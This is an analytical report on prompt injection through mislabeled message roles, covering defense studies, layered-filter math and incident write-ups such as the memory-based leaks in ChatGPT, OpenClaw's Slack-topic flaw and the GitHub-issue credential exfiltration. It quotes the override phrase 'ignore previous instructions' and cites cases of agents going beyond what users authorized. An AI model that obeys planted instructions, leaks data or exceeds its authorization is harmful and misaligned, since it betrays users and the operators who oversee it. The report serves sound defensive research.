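One reason developers put outside text in a system or developer message is to make the model pay more attention to it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, about the company's coding agent, explains that a message's role indicates how much weight its content should have. A developer who wants the model to answer from a store's returns policy, not from its general knowledge, might reasonably put the policy in one of these messages. Some plugins append retrieved text to the system prompt, and Kaya and colleagues guess that the plugins' developers do this to make sure the model uses it.

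The available roles also don't always fit outside text. A tool message normally answers a tool call from the model, but an application that searches for documents before contacting the model has no call to answer. The developer could write an artificial call into the history, but adding the documents to the existing system or developer message is easier. The documents could also go in the user message, though the developer may worry that the model will mistake them for the customer's words.

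LangChain recommends searching before calling the model, partly for speed. Letting the model decide when to search takes two calls, one to write the query and another to answer, and the model may skip a search it needs. Neither reason requires putting the retrieved passages in the system prompt. LangChain's version that adds them to the user's message also needs only one call.

Caching is a better reason to put memories in the system prompt. Providers can reuse earlier computation when a request begins with the same text as the previous one. Nous Research therefore loads memories at the start of a session and doesn't update them in the prompt until the next session. This reason doesn't apply to LangChain's retrieval example, which puts new passages in the system prompt for each question and so prevents the provider from reusing most of the earlier computation.

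Many developers probably never deliberately choose to put outside text in a system or developer message. LlamaIndex's "context" mode puts it there automatically, and website owners who install a chatbot plugin may not know that messages have roles. Most of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied don't show the retrieved text in the owner's dashboard, so an owner would have trouble noticing a stranger's review in it.

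### How common it is

The most direct evidence comes from the same plugin study. Fifteen of the 17 plugins can collect text from the owner's website automatically, and in tests they picked up third-party content along with the owner's. Seven insert this text as system messages or append it to the system prompt. Four use the assistant role, three the user role, and only one the tool role.

The seven that use the system role were installed on nearly 13,000 of the 17,474 chatbot websites the researchers found in April 2025, or about three-quarters. The number of chatbots with outside text in their system prompts may be lower, because some owners may not have turned on automatic collection, and only 125 of the 200 sites the researchers checked in 2024 had a working chatbot.

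The researchers could read the roles from OpenAI's logs for the WordPress plugins. For most of the others, they had to put a chatbot in a "debug mode" and ask it which role some text had come from. They took the majority answer over five products. A model's report about its own input is weaker evidence than a log, but in the researchers' tests the method gave the right answer whenever the model complied.

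They also checked whether real customer reviews were reaching chatbots. They randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin, one of the seven that use the system role. Of these shops, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. When the researchers asked those 36 chatbots about specific complaints, 13 gave details from the reviews. The true number may be higher, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers. The shops whose chatbots gave these details appear to be doing something very similar to the kettle example.

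These figures mainly describe small organizations, because the study left out more expensive business products such as Zendesk. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, studied a broader range of software, using 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications. Of these templates, 50.9% had a blank for a document or other main content, 24.5% had one for a user's question and 43.4% had one for a short value such as a language or username. But they didn't separate system messages from user messages, so these percentages don't show how much of the inserted text had a trusted role. "Text" was the second most common name for a blank, and someone reviewing the template couldn't tell from that name who wrote the content.

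Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analyzed 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, from 62 companies. They sorted the text by purpose and found that about 58% of the words concerned tools and how to use them, while 7.4% concerned memory and context. They didn't count variables or measure how much of the text came from outside the companies.

No published study appears to have measured how often system prompts in general contain variable or outside text. Leaked prompts alone can't give a reliable count, because they show the finished text without marking which parts the code filled in.

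## Which defenses fail when text carries the wrong role?

Once the shop's code has pasted the kettle review into the system message, the planted instruction may get past a screening filter, the model's own training, a judge of tool calls and the checks on later requests. The filter is the simplest case. Lakera Guard, for example, skips system text, so it misses even the crudest attack there. In one of Lakera's examples, a tool returns a customer's account record that ends with an added command to ignore the model's instructions and email all customer data to an attacker. Guard flags this command in a tool message but wouldn't check it in a system message.

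### How much more weight the model gives the text

With the review in the system message, the instruction hierarchy works against the shop. Estévez (2025), in *Where You Inject Matters*, measured the effect for the security company NCC Group. In the experiment, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini answered a user's question from some supplied context that contained a planted instruction. The instruction told the model to summarize the conversation, encode the summary and print a web link with the encoded text in its address. Anyone who opened the link would send the summary to the site's owner. Estévez ran the simulation 100 times for each role and counted how often the model printed such a link:

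| Role of the planted text | Success rate |
|---|---|
| System | 86% |
| Assistant | 92% |
| User | 52% |

The gap between the user role and the other two is far too large to be chance, though the gap between system and assistant could be. But Estévez tested only one payload on one small, old model. Estévez uses this test to advise confining outside data to user messages, even though it left out the tool role, which is intended for tool results.

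Kaya and colleagues ran a larger test that included the tool role. They simulated a shop selling water bottles and planted a comment on a product page telling the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. A customer then asked about the product. They tried this on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with three system prompts, with and without tags around the retrieved text, and ran each combination ten times. On average, the attack succeeded in about a third of runs when the code appended the page's text to the system prompt, 32% when the text was in a user message, and 9% when it was in a tool message.

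The averages don't show how much the models differed. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the comment in seven to nine of every ten runs when the comment was in the system prompt, and in at most one in ten when it was in a tool message. GPT-4o never obeyed the comment in the system prompt, but under four of the six settings it obeyed the comment in a user message in nine or ten of every ten runs. The model Estévez used, gpt-4o-mini, obeyed it once in 300 runs, so an attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker asks for and how.

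Position may also explain part of the result, because the experiment varied it along with role. Text appended to the system prompt came before the customer's question, while text in the other roles came after it. The role label also isn't the only thing that affects the model. Ye and colleagues found that injected text succeeds more often when the model internally represents it as user-like, even after accounting for its declared role.

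In a separate experiment, Kaya and colleagues forged whole messages asking a sales chatbot to write code. With the least restrictive system prompt, OpenAI's models complied in 49 of 50 runs when the forged message had the system role, 26 when it had the assistant role and none when it had the user role. When the shop's own prompt explicitly prohibited coding, forged system messages worked in only 12 of 50 runs, so a specific rule can offer some protection even against text with the same authority. But attackers could still misuse the chatbot's tools under the stricter prompts.

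Correctly labeled attacks have since become much less successful, at least against some models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 indirect injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without additional safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation tested injections that agents encounter through tools and web pages. No one appears to have published a comparison of roles on a 2026 model, so we don't know how much of this resistance would remain if an integrator put the same text in the system message. If the models gained it partly by learning to distrust tool results, some of it would presumably disappear.

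### Whether a judge of tool calls takes the text as permission

Some applications have another model judge each tool call before it runs. Lakera's *Agent Behavior Defense* describes one such model, the Dangerous Deviation detector, which is still in beta. It flags a call only if the call is dangerous (it leaks data, widens someone's access or destroys something) and nothing in the "trusted messages", those with the user or system role, justifies it. Instructions in tool results never count as justification.

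A refund doesn't clearly fit any of these kinds of danger, so the detector might allow the kettle refund whichever message contained the review. Suppose instead that the shop's assistant can send email, and the planted sentence is an instruction to send the customer's order history to an outside address. If the review is in a tool message, the detector should flag the call because it leaks data and no trusted message justifies it. If the review is in the system message, the detector may allow the call because the instruction is in a trusted message.

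This is an inference from Lakera's documentation, since there seems to be no published test of the detector on poisoned system text. The detector might well recognize that an instruction inside a product review doesn't come from the shop. But Lakera says it currently prioritizes avoiding false alarms over catching every marginal case, and an instruction could become a marginal case if a trusted message appears to justify it.

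Lakera's advice on false alarms could even lead developers to create mislabeled text. When the detector flags a call, Lakera suggests making sure that a message with the user role explicitly requests the action. The proper way to do this is to ask the user to confirm, but a user message written by the application's code would prevent the flag just as well, without any evidence that the user wants the action.

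Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar failure. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, so a hostile web page can't influence it directly. But when the main agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction becomes the subagent's user message, "so tasks look fully authorized". Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier before the handover, when the task can still be identified as the agent's choice.

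The classifier also tends to accept weak evidence of permission. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorized. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. If the classifier can mistake a vague remark from a real user for permission, it can probably make the same mistake with an explicit instruction that is wrongly labeled as the user's.

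According to Anthropic's current documentation, the auto mode classifier also reads a project's CLAUDE.md file, so instructions in a stranger's project may reach both the classifier and the agent. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization, even if a user requests them. Lakera's list of forbidden tools also applies regardless of permission. Neither kind of rule can settle a case like the refund, which the shop wants only some of the time.

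OpenAI's check, which compares tool calls with the user's goal, would be better suited to the shop's mistake, but it would have the same weakness as the others if the code put the review in a user message.

### Later calls

Each time the customer writes, the model receives the planted sentence again and Guard skips it. Guard also skips older messages in other roles, because earlier calls should have checked them.

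That expectation can fail. Four of the plugins in Kaya and colleagues' study put website text in an assistant message. Suppose an application inserts such a message just before the customer's question, then calls Guard for the first time. The website text is as new as the question, but its role and position make it look like an old reply from the model. Under Lakera's rules, Guard would probably treat it as history and check only the question. A visitor who forges earlier turns in the browser would benefit in the same way, because no filter has checked those turns.

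### Why adding layers helps less than it seems

Suppose that the shop's filter stops 90% of attacks in user messages and skips system messages, and that the attacks it misses are as persuasive as those it stops. Estévez's success rates without a filter are 52% in user messages and 86% in system messages. The filter cuts the first rate to 5.2% and leaves the second unchanged, so attacks succeed about 16.5 times as often in system messages. The missing filter accounts for a factor of 10, and the difference between Estévez's two rates for a factor of only about 1.65.

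The shop moved its review from a tool message, a case Estévez didn't test. With Kaya and colleagues' averages and the same hypothetical filter, the comparison is between 0.9% and about a third, nearly 40 times as many.

The 90% and the independence are both assumptions, and an attacker can undermine the independence assumption. Someone who can post many reviews can keep rewording the sentence until one version gets past the filter and also persuades the model.

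The usual case for stacking defenses assumes that they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if ten independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all of them fail together once in ten billion times. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested this assumption for filters on agents' actions, using 560 actions that a filter should block. Two model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. The pair would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but it missed 5.2%. Pairing one of the judges with fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

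Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers instead of 2. Using judges from different companies brought little improvement. The fixed rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set covering areas they weren't written for. Yang didn't test an attacker who adapts to the defenses.

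Much of the overlap in such studies may come from some cases being hard for every defense. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studied defenses against jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its provider's rules), found that case difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between the defenses' failures. Yang's estimates of this share for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. A wrong role can cause a shared failure even when the attack is easy to recognize. The filter skips the text, the model gives it priority and the judge accepts it as permission, all because the integrator's code set one field incorrectly.

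A hypothetical calculation shows how this affects layered defenses. Suppose one attack in 20 arrives in a system message and the rest arrive in user messages. Each added layer independently stops 90% of the attacks that reach it in user messages and none of those in system messages. The model obeys the attacks that get through at Estévez's rates.

| Defenses | Success if every attack is in a user message | Success if 1 in 20 is in a system message |
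|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 52% | 53.7% |
| Model and one layer | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| Model and two layers | 0.52% | 4.8% |
| Model and three layers | 0.05% | 4.3% |

The second layer only about halves successful attacks, when it should cut them tenfold, and the third makes almost no difference. Adding more layers of this kind can't bring the rate below 4.3%, which is one-twentieth of 86%. Correcting half of the wrong labels would lower that floor to about 2.2%. This is close to the worst case, because real layers won't all fail completely on mislabeled text.

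Layered defenses work better together when they rely on different information. Anthropic argues that auto mode's two defenses compound because its injection scanner reads tool results while its classifier never does. An attack must therefore get past the scanner and also steer the agent into an action that the classifier will accept without having read the attack. This argument is sound for text in tool results but no longer holds if the same text also reaches the classifier in a user message.

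### The confused deputy

Computer security has long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost. The compiler had some authority from Tymshare and some from the user, and Hardy writes that it had "no way to keep them apart".

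The shop's assistant likewise has the shop's authority to issue refunds while it handles text from customers and strangers. Message roles are supposed to help the model keep these sources apart. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a confused-deputy attack, in which content that entered as data is reinterpreted as an instruction with the user's authority. When the review is in the system message, the shop's code has already presented data as an instruction before the model runs.

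Tymshare first let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Estévez addresses a similar shortage of categories by suggesting that providers add a "data" role for outside context. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, not just its name. A message role includes no comparable proof of permission.

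Tymshare's problem had a solution, but the same problem in language models may not. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The article recommends using non-AI safeguards to limit what the system can do. It also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, the shop's assistant would lose access to the refund tool as soon as it received a stranger's review. But the application would have to know that the review came from a stranger. If it relied on the message role, it would treat the review as the shop's own text and leave the refund tool available.

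## What have real incidents shown?

Researchers and vendors have documented several products that put a stranger's text in a trusted message role, including ChatGPT, the personal assistant OpenClaw and the code editor platform Eclipse Theia. These cases are all demonstrations or vulnerability reports, with no known victims. Other attacks on AI products, including the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, may not have involved mislabeled text.

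### Memories planted in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can save facts about a user and recall them in later conversations. In 2024 Johann Rehberger, who publishes his security research on the blog Embrace The Red, showed that strangers could write to this memory. His first post on the subject, *ChatGPT*, explored doing this through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing.

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a complete attack on ChatGPT's macOS app. The user asks ChatGPT to open a web page or analyze a document that contains a planted instruction. The instruction makes ChatGPT save a memory that directs it to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker. ChatGPT then includes an image in its replies and writes the conversation into the image's web address. When the app loads the image, which can be invisible, the attacker's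 server receives the text. The memory applies to every new chat, so the leak continues in conversations unrelated to the page or document.

The attacker's words thus reached the model twice, first in a web page, presumably inside a tool message with no authority, and then as a saved memory. According to Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), ChatGPT keeps saved memories in its system prompt. The system role was the wrong label for this memory, because the order came from whoever wrote the page. But the attack had already succeeded once under what was probably the right label. It's also unclear how much being in the system prompt helped the attack. A memory loaded into a user message might have worked just as well, and Rehberger didn't compare the two.

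OpenAI already had a check for whether an image or link is safe to display. It had protected the web version of ChatGPT since December 2023, but each app had to run the check itself, and the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 still vulnerable to the leak. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that websites could plant memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a full demonstration of the leak. In September OpenAI fixed the image problem in a new version of the macOS app, but websites could still plant memories.

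OpenAI later restricted what memories could do. *ZombieAgent*, an account by the security company Radware of attacks it reported in September 2025, lists two of the restrictions. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat that used a connector, which links it to a service such as Gmail, and it would not open an attacker's web address stored in a memory. ChatGPT had also stopped adding data to web addresses, a step Rehberger's attack had relied on.

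Radware got around all three. It put instructions in a file, and when a user shared the file with ChatGPT, the model saved two rules to its memory. Under the first, ChatGPT would read a certain email from the attacker whenever the user wrote, and do what the email said. Under the second, it would save any sensitive information the user shared. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory after a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open Gmail. The email listed a web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT leaked the stolen data by opening the addresses that spelled it out, one character at a time. Radware also altered a medical history stored in memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 2025.

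According to the programmer Simon Willison, who relied on Rehberger's investigation, ChatGPT's system prompt also began to include a detailed summary of the user's earlier chats. OpenAI has since introduced a new version of memory called Dreaming V3, so Rehberger's 2025 findings about the system prompt may be out of date.

### Slack topics and system events in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own devices and connect to services such as the workplace chat program Slack. NVD's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that OpenClaw, up to version 2026.2.2, could copy the topics and descriptions of Slack channels into the model's system prompt. Anyone able to edit a channel's topic could therefore write part of that prompt. This is the closest of all the documented cases to the kettle review.

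PT Security's *PT-2026-20318* (2026) says the flaw could cause unintended tool calls and expose data if the assistant is allowed to run tools, and rates its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. OpenClaw's developers fixed it in version 2026.2.3. In the same month, OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reported that OpenClaw also put the path of its working folder into the system prompt without sanitizing it. An attacker who could get OpenClaw to run in a folder with a specially crafted name could use that name for prompt injection.

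OpenClaw also tells the model about events, such as the result of a background task, and marks each event as trusted or untrusted. Four more advisories concern less trusted text that appeared under the trusted heading "System:".

- OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) covers the contents of requests that wake the assistant.
- GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) covers output from background tasks.
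- Corgea's *Agent hook events could enqueue trusted system events from unsanitized external input* covers events from hooks, pieces of code that run at set points in the agent's work.
- GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) covers scheduled jobs started by a web request.

OpenClaw added the output of scheduled jobs to the main session without the setting "trusted: false", so it reached the model as a trusted event. GitLab's entry describes this as "a trust-labeling issue" that can make a prompt injection stronger but doesn't by itself get past OpenClaw's access controls, tool policy or sandbox.

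The developers fixed these flaws one at a time, for wake requests in version 2026.4.8, for hooks in 2026.4.10 and for scheduled jobs in 2026.4.20. The program seems to have treated unmarked events as trusted, so each part that handled outside text had to add the mark, and forgetting it caused no visible error.

The severity ratings vary more than the flaws do. OSV rates the wake-request flaw 8.5 out of 10 and the folder-path flaw 8.6, while the text of GitLab's entry on scheduled jobs describes the severity as low but the entry lists a medium score of 5.3. Part of the spread comes from different versions of the scoring system, but raters also have to guess how much authority a trusted label adds, with few experiments to guide them.

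"System:" is OpenClaw's own heading, and the advisories don't specify which message role the events are sent in. If they are sent in a user message, a filter that reads user messages would still check them, and a model that follows the instruction hierarchy would give them a user's authority at most. The Slack topics, by contrast, went into the actual system prompt.

### Project files and task titles in coding tools

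Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, includes an AI chat. Eclipse Foundation's *Indirect Prompt Injection via Auto-Loaded Workspace Prompt Template Files in AI Chat* describes a flaw that Piotr Ryciak reported. When a developer opened a project, Theia automatically loaded any prompt templates in a certain folder of that project. The templates could add to the assistant's system prompts or replace them. A developer who opened a stranger's project could therefore end up with an assistant that followed the stranger's instructions instead of the original ones.

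Ryciak's original report, Eclipse Foundation's *Identified Vulnerabilities in Eclipse Theia AI Features*, notes that the override worked on macOS but only intermittently on Windows, depending on the message and the template. To do damage, an attacker had to combine the override with other features, which Theia offered even in projects that the developer hadn't marked as trusted. One of these features could leak data through images, as in the attack on ChatGPT, and another could run commands. Version 1.71.0 fixed the template flaw.

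Ryciak also found that instructions in a folder's name could influence the assistant. An assistant analyzing a project would normally see folder names in a tool result, so this second attack probably worked even though the instructions were correctly labeled.

CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists similar flaws under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. One affected veans, an add-on that gives coding agents access to the task manager Vikunja. Before version 2.7.1, veans copied project titles and task descriptions word for word into what CIRCL's entry calls the agent's "authoritative instruction block". It did this at the start of each session and again before the agent summarized a long conversation, so planted text could remain after the summary. Anyone with write access to a project could get a colleague's agent to change code or run commands.

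Another entry concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, a coding agent. A published exploit uses AGENTS.md, an instruction file stored with a project's code, to make the agent run commands. The developers changed the program in version 2.53.0. Other coding assistants load such files by design. Whether loading the file counts as a flaw seems to depend on how a program handles a stranger's project and whether the developer using it gets a chance to refuse. The entry doesn't include the message role in which Reasonix sent the file.

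A third entry concerns GitLab, a code-hosting platform. A logged-in user could insert content into the instructions of GitLab's AI agent and cause commands to run under other users' names. GitLab staff found the problem and fixed it in October 2026. According to the entry, GitLab failed to neutralize "special elements" while assembling the conversation. The flaw seems similar to the one in Semantic Kernel, where tags in an email could open a new system message, but the description is too short to confirm this.

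### Forged system and user messages

The chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied accepted system messages written by website visitors. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications in JavaScript, made the same mistake easy for many developers. According to the security company Aikido, versions up to 6.0.169 silently accepted system messages inside the list of conversation messages. If an application filled that list directly from a visitor's browser, the visitor could add a system message that overrode the developer's instructions. The toolkit can't detect where an application got its list, so the version number alone isn't enough to determine how many applications were vulnerable.

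Version 6.0.170 of the AI SDK introduced a setting that controls whether the message list may contain system messages. The changelog is inconsistent about the default. According to the entry for 6.0.170, and to Aikido, the SDK warns about such messages, but according to the entry for 6.0.188, it rejects them unless the developer allows them. If the SDK only warns, a forged message still reaches the model, and a developer who upgraded without reading the logs might not notice. Developers can avoid the uncertainty by configuring the SDK to reject system messages in the list.

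An attacker can also forge a user message. *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* (Corona, 2026) describes an attack that needs only a link. llama-server is part of llama.cpp, a program for running open models on one's own computer. Its web page takes text from the link's address and immediately submits it as the first user message of a new conversation, so someone who clicks the link sends a message they didn't write. If the model is allowed to use tools, that message could lead it to run code or leak data, although by default the page asks the user to approve each tool call.

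Open WebUI, another interface for self-hosted models, had a similar flaw until version 0.9.6. *CVE-2026-54007* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, explains that another website could fill in a prompt and submit it in a logged-in user's session. The person who reported the flaw confirmed this with a test page that started new chats.

Web developers have long called this type of attack cross-site request forgery. It defeats defenses that treat user messages as evidence of what the user wants, such as Lakera's detector for dangerous tool calls and OpenAI's injection check. A filter that screens user messages for attacks would at least scan the attacker's text.

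### Attacks that don't need a wrong label

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed an attack through GitHub, where developers store code and report problems as "issues".

 

Liu and colleagues summarize an attack that begins when the attacker posts an issue containing instructions in a public project. When the project's developer asks a coding agent to deal with the open issues, the agent fetches them through GitHub's tool server and follows the planted instructions. It searches the developer's private projects, copies files containing credentials and posts them in the public project.

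The agent fetched the issue with a tool call, so the text was almost certainly labeled correctly as a tool result, but the model followed the instructions in it anyway. The attack also depended on the agent having access to the private projects while it read text from the public one, and no label would have changed that access.

Liu and colleagues' attack hides instructions in online setup guides. It got coding agents to write a malicious command into a configuration file in all nine combinations of agent and editor they tested. The command runs later, when the developer builds the project or does another routine task. Once the command is in the file, the attack no longer needs the model or a label. In ChatGPT's case, by contrast, the model had to read and follow the planted memory again in each chat.

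A week after OpenAI released Agent Builder, which lets people without programming experience connect several agents, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on a workflow made with it. PromptArmor built a sales workflow in which one agent read responses to a public web form, a second fetched recent contacts from the company's customer records, and a third emailed promising customers. PromptArmor then submitted a form response that claimed to come from a partner working to finalize a deal. The third agent emailed the confidential customer data to the address PromptArmor had supplied.

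PromptArmor had placed OpenAI's jailbreak check just before the last agent, with the default model and threshold, but the check let the text through. In its displayed reasoning, the first agent recognized the injection and decided not to act on it, but it considered passing the text on unchanged to be safe because that was its normal job.

PromptArmor's account doesn't identify which role the form text had when it reached the last agent. OpenAI advises builders to keep untrusted variables out of developer messages, so the tool evidently allows builders to put them there, but nothing shows that PromptArmor did. By the time the last agent received the text, it was also another agent's output, and none of the five standard roles would have indicated that a stranger wrote it. OpenAI already acknowledged that such workflows are open to injection and left precautions, such as requiring a person's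 approval, to the builder.

EchoLeak is even harder to classify. The research group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft has since fixed it. According to Willison, the attacker got instructions into Microsoft 365 Copilot, which made it retrieve and leak private data without the victim clicking anything. He considers it an extended version of an attack that had already worked on a dozen other products. But he doesn't say where in the request Microsoft put the attacker's text. The victim would see the same leak whether the text was in a tool result, which would mean the model ignored a correct label, or in a system message, which would mean Microsoft mislabeled it.

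Some of the most severe entries in CIRCL's list don't mention labels. Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, two agents for financial work, read web pages and could run commands without anyone's approval. An instruction planted on a page could therefore make them run commands, and in Vibe-Trading's case those commands had full control of the system. Vibe-Trading's flaw scores 8.7, while the flaw in veans scores 2.1 on the same scale, even though veans presented outside text as authoritative. An attacker can exploit Vibe-Trading with just a web page, whereas exploiting veans requires an account in the project.

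### Evidence of real attacks

None of these accounts describes an attacker using one of the flaws against a real user. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds an exploitation status to many new vulnerability records. Of the first nine records in CIRCL's list, all from October and November 2026, CISA marked four as "poc", meaning a public proof of concept exists, and five as "none".

This is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. CISA set each status within eight days of the record's publication, so the status wouldn't reflect later attacks. Victims may also not realize what happened, because their logs might show an instruction in a system message with nothing to indicate that the integrator hadn't written it.

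Vulnerability databases don't provide a count of mislabeling either, because they have no category for it. CIRCL lists 29 entries under the closest category, including one for a chatbot that revealed its system prompt and one for a building-control software installer, which mentions language models only in the category's name. A search of that category alone would miss the entries for OpenClaw's Slack topics, wake requests and scheduled jobs, which are under other categories, such as code injection and insufficient checks on the authenticity of data.

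Demonstrations are much easier to find. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in AI tools. Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) that by the middle of the month the reports had covered ChatGPT, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several others. The number of demonstrations reflects how many products researchers have tested, so it doesn't measure how often criminals attack them.

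### Injections on the live web

People plant instructions for AI systems on real websites. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive of the web from October 2025. They looked for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, roughly one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts, roughly one in 87,000. An agent that read a thousand random pages a day would encounter such a page about every four months on average, but because the pages are clustered on a few hosts, most agents would encounter either none or many.

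Very few of these injections resemble the kettle review. Site operators wrote 80.6% of them, and another 17.6% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job postings. The remaining 1.8%, or 220 injections on 127 pages, were in comments and other contributions from users.

Results from two more search services raised the total to 15,387. More than half of these were meant to disrupt the AI system, and the most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from automated collection, or to expose bots by asking any AI reader to include a certain word. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a product, website or person. Only 13 were for obtaining secrets or system prompts, and 157 contained commands such as one to delete a database.

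The search misses attacks that avoid the familiar phrases, possibly including PromptArmor's false business partner, so the true number is higher. The search also covers only the public web, while many of the attacks on named products began in an email, a shared file, a Slack channel or a project's code.

About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. More than half were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends along with the page. An application that passes only a page's visible text to the model would not pass on these hidden injections.

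Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 models to summarize web pages containing the injections. When the models received the page as plain text, they complied with the injections in up to 8% of trials, and the smaller models complied most often. When the format preserved the page's structure, they complied in 0.2% to 1.1% of trials. Converting a page to plain text removes clues about which part of the page a sentence came from, much as pasting a review into the system message removes the clue that a tool returned it.

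These figures don't measure mislabeling, because a web page has no message role until an application fetches it.

### The cases by cause

In the table, a label counts as wrong if the public record shows outside text in a place meant for a more trusted source. None of the accounts shows whether the right label would have stopped the attack. ChatGPT's memory appears twice because the attack had two steps.

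| Case | Cause | Basis for the classification | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, planted memory in later chats | Wrong label | Saved memories were in the system prompt | Demonstration |
| OpenClaw, Slack topics | Wrong label | Topics were in the system prompt | Vulnerability report |
| OpenClaw, events | Wrong label | Outside text had the trusted "System:" heading; message role unknown | Vulnerability reports |
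| Eclipse Theia | Wrong label | Project files could replace the system prompt | Demonstration |
| veans | Wrong label | Task text was in the "authoritative instruction block"; message role unknown | Vulnerability report |
| AI SDK | Wrong label | Visitors could send system messages through some applications | Vulnerability report |
| llama-server and Open WebUI | Wrong label | Another person's text became a user message | Vulnerability report; demonstration |
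| ChatGPT, web page that plants the memory | Correct label ignored, probably | Page content normally arrives as a tool result | Demonstration |
| GitHub issue | Correct label ignored, almost certainly | The agent fetched the issue with a tool | Demonstration |
| Agent Builder | Not determinable | Role of the form text unknown | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak | Not determinable | Role of the attacker's text unknown | Vulnerability report |
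| DeepSeek-Reasonix | Not determinable | Role of the instruction file unknown | Demonstration |
| GitLab's AI agent | Not determinable | Description too brief | Vulnerability report |

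## Do models follow role labels when the labels are correct?

Suppose the shop correctly puts the kettle review in a tool message. The label protects the shop only if the model gives the review less authority because of it, and no software enforces that. Models learn to do this from training examples, but imperfectly. Newer models resist correctly labeled attacks much better than models from 2024 did, but an attacker who can choose the wording can still get a model to follow instructions despite the label. In one kind of task, the tool label made attacks more successful.

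### How companies train models to rank roles

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, put the parts in messages with different roles, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. To get realistic injections, they trained a second model to write text that misled the first, and inserted this text into web search results.

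Under this version of the hierarchy, models were supposed to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. OpenAI's later Model Spec is less strict because it lets users delegate authority to such text.

The training raised resistance to attacks by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for attacks that the researchers had deliberately left out of it, including injections through tools other than web browsing. Describing the ranking in a system message, without the training, worked much less well. On two tests of harmless requests, the trained model refused more often than a comparison model. Wallace and colleagues still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

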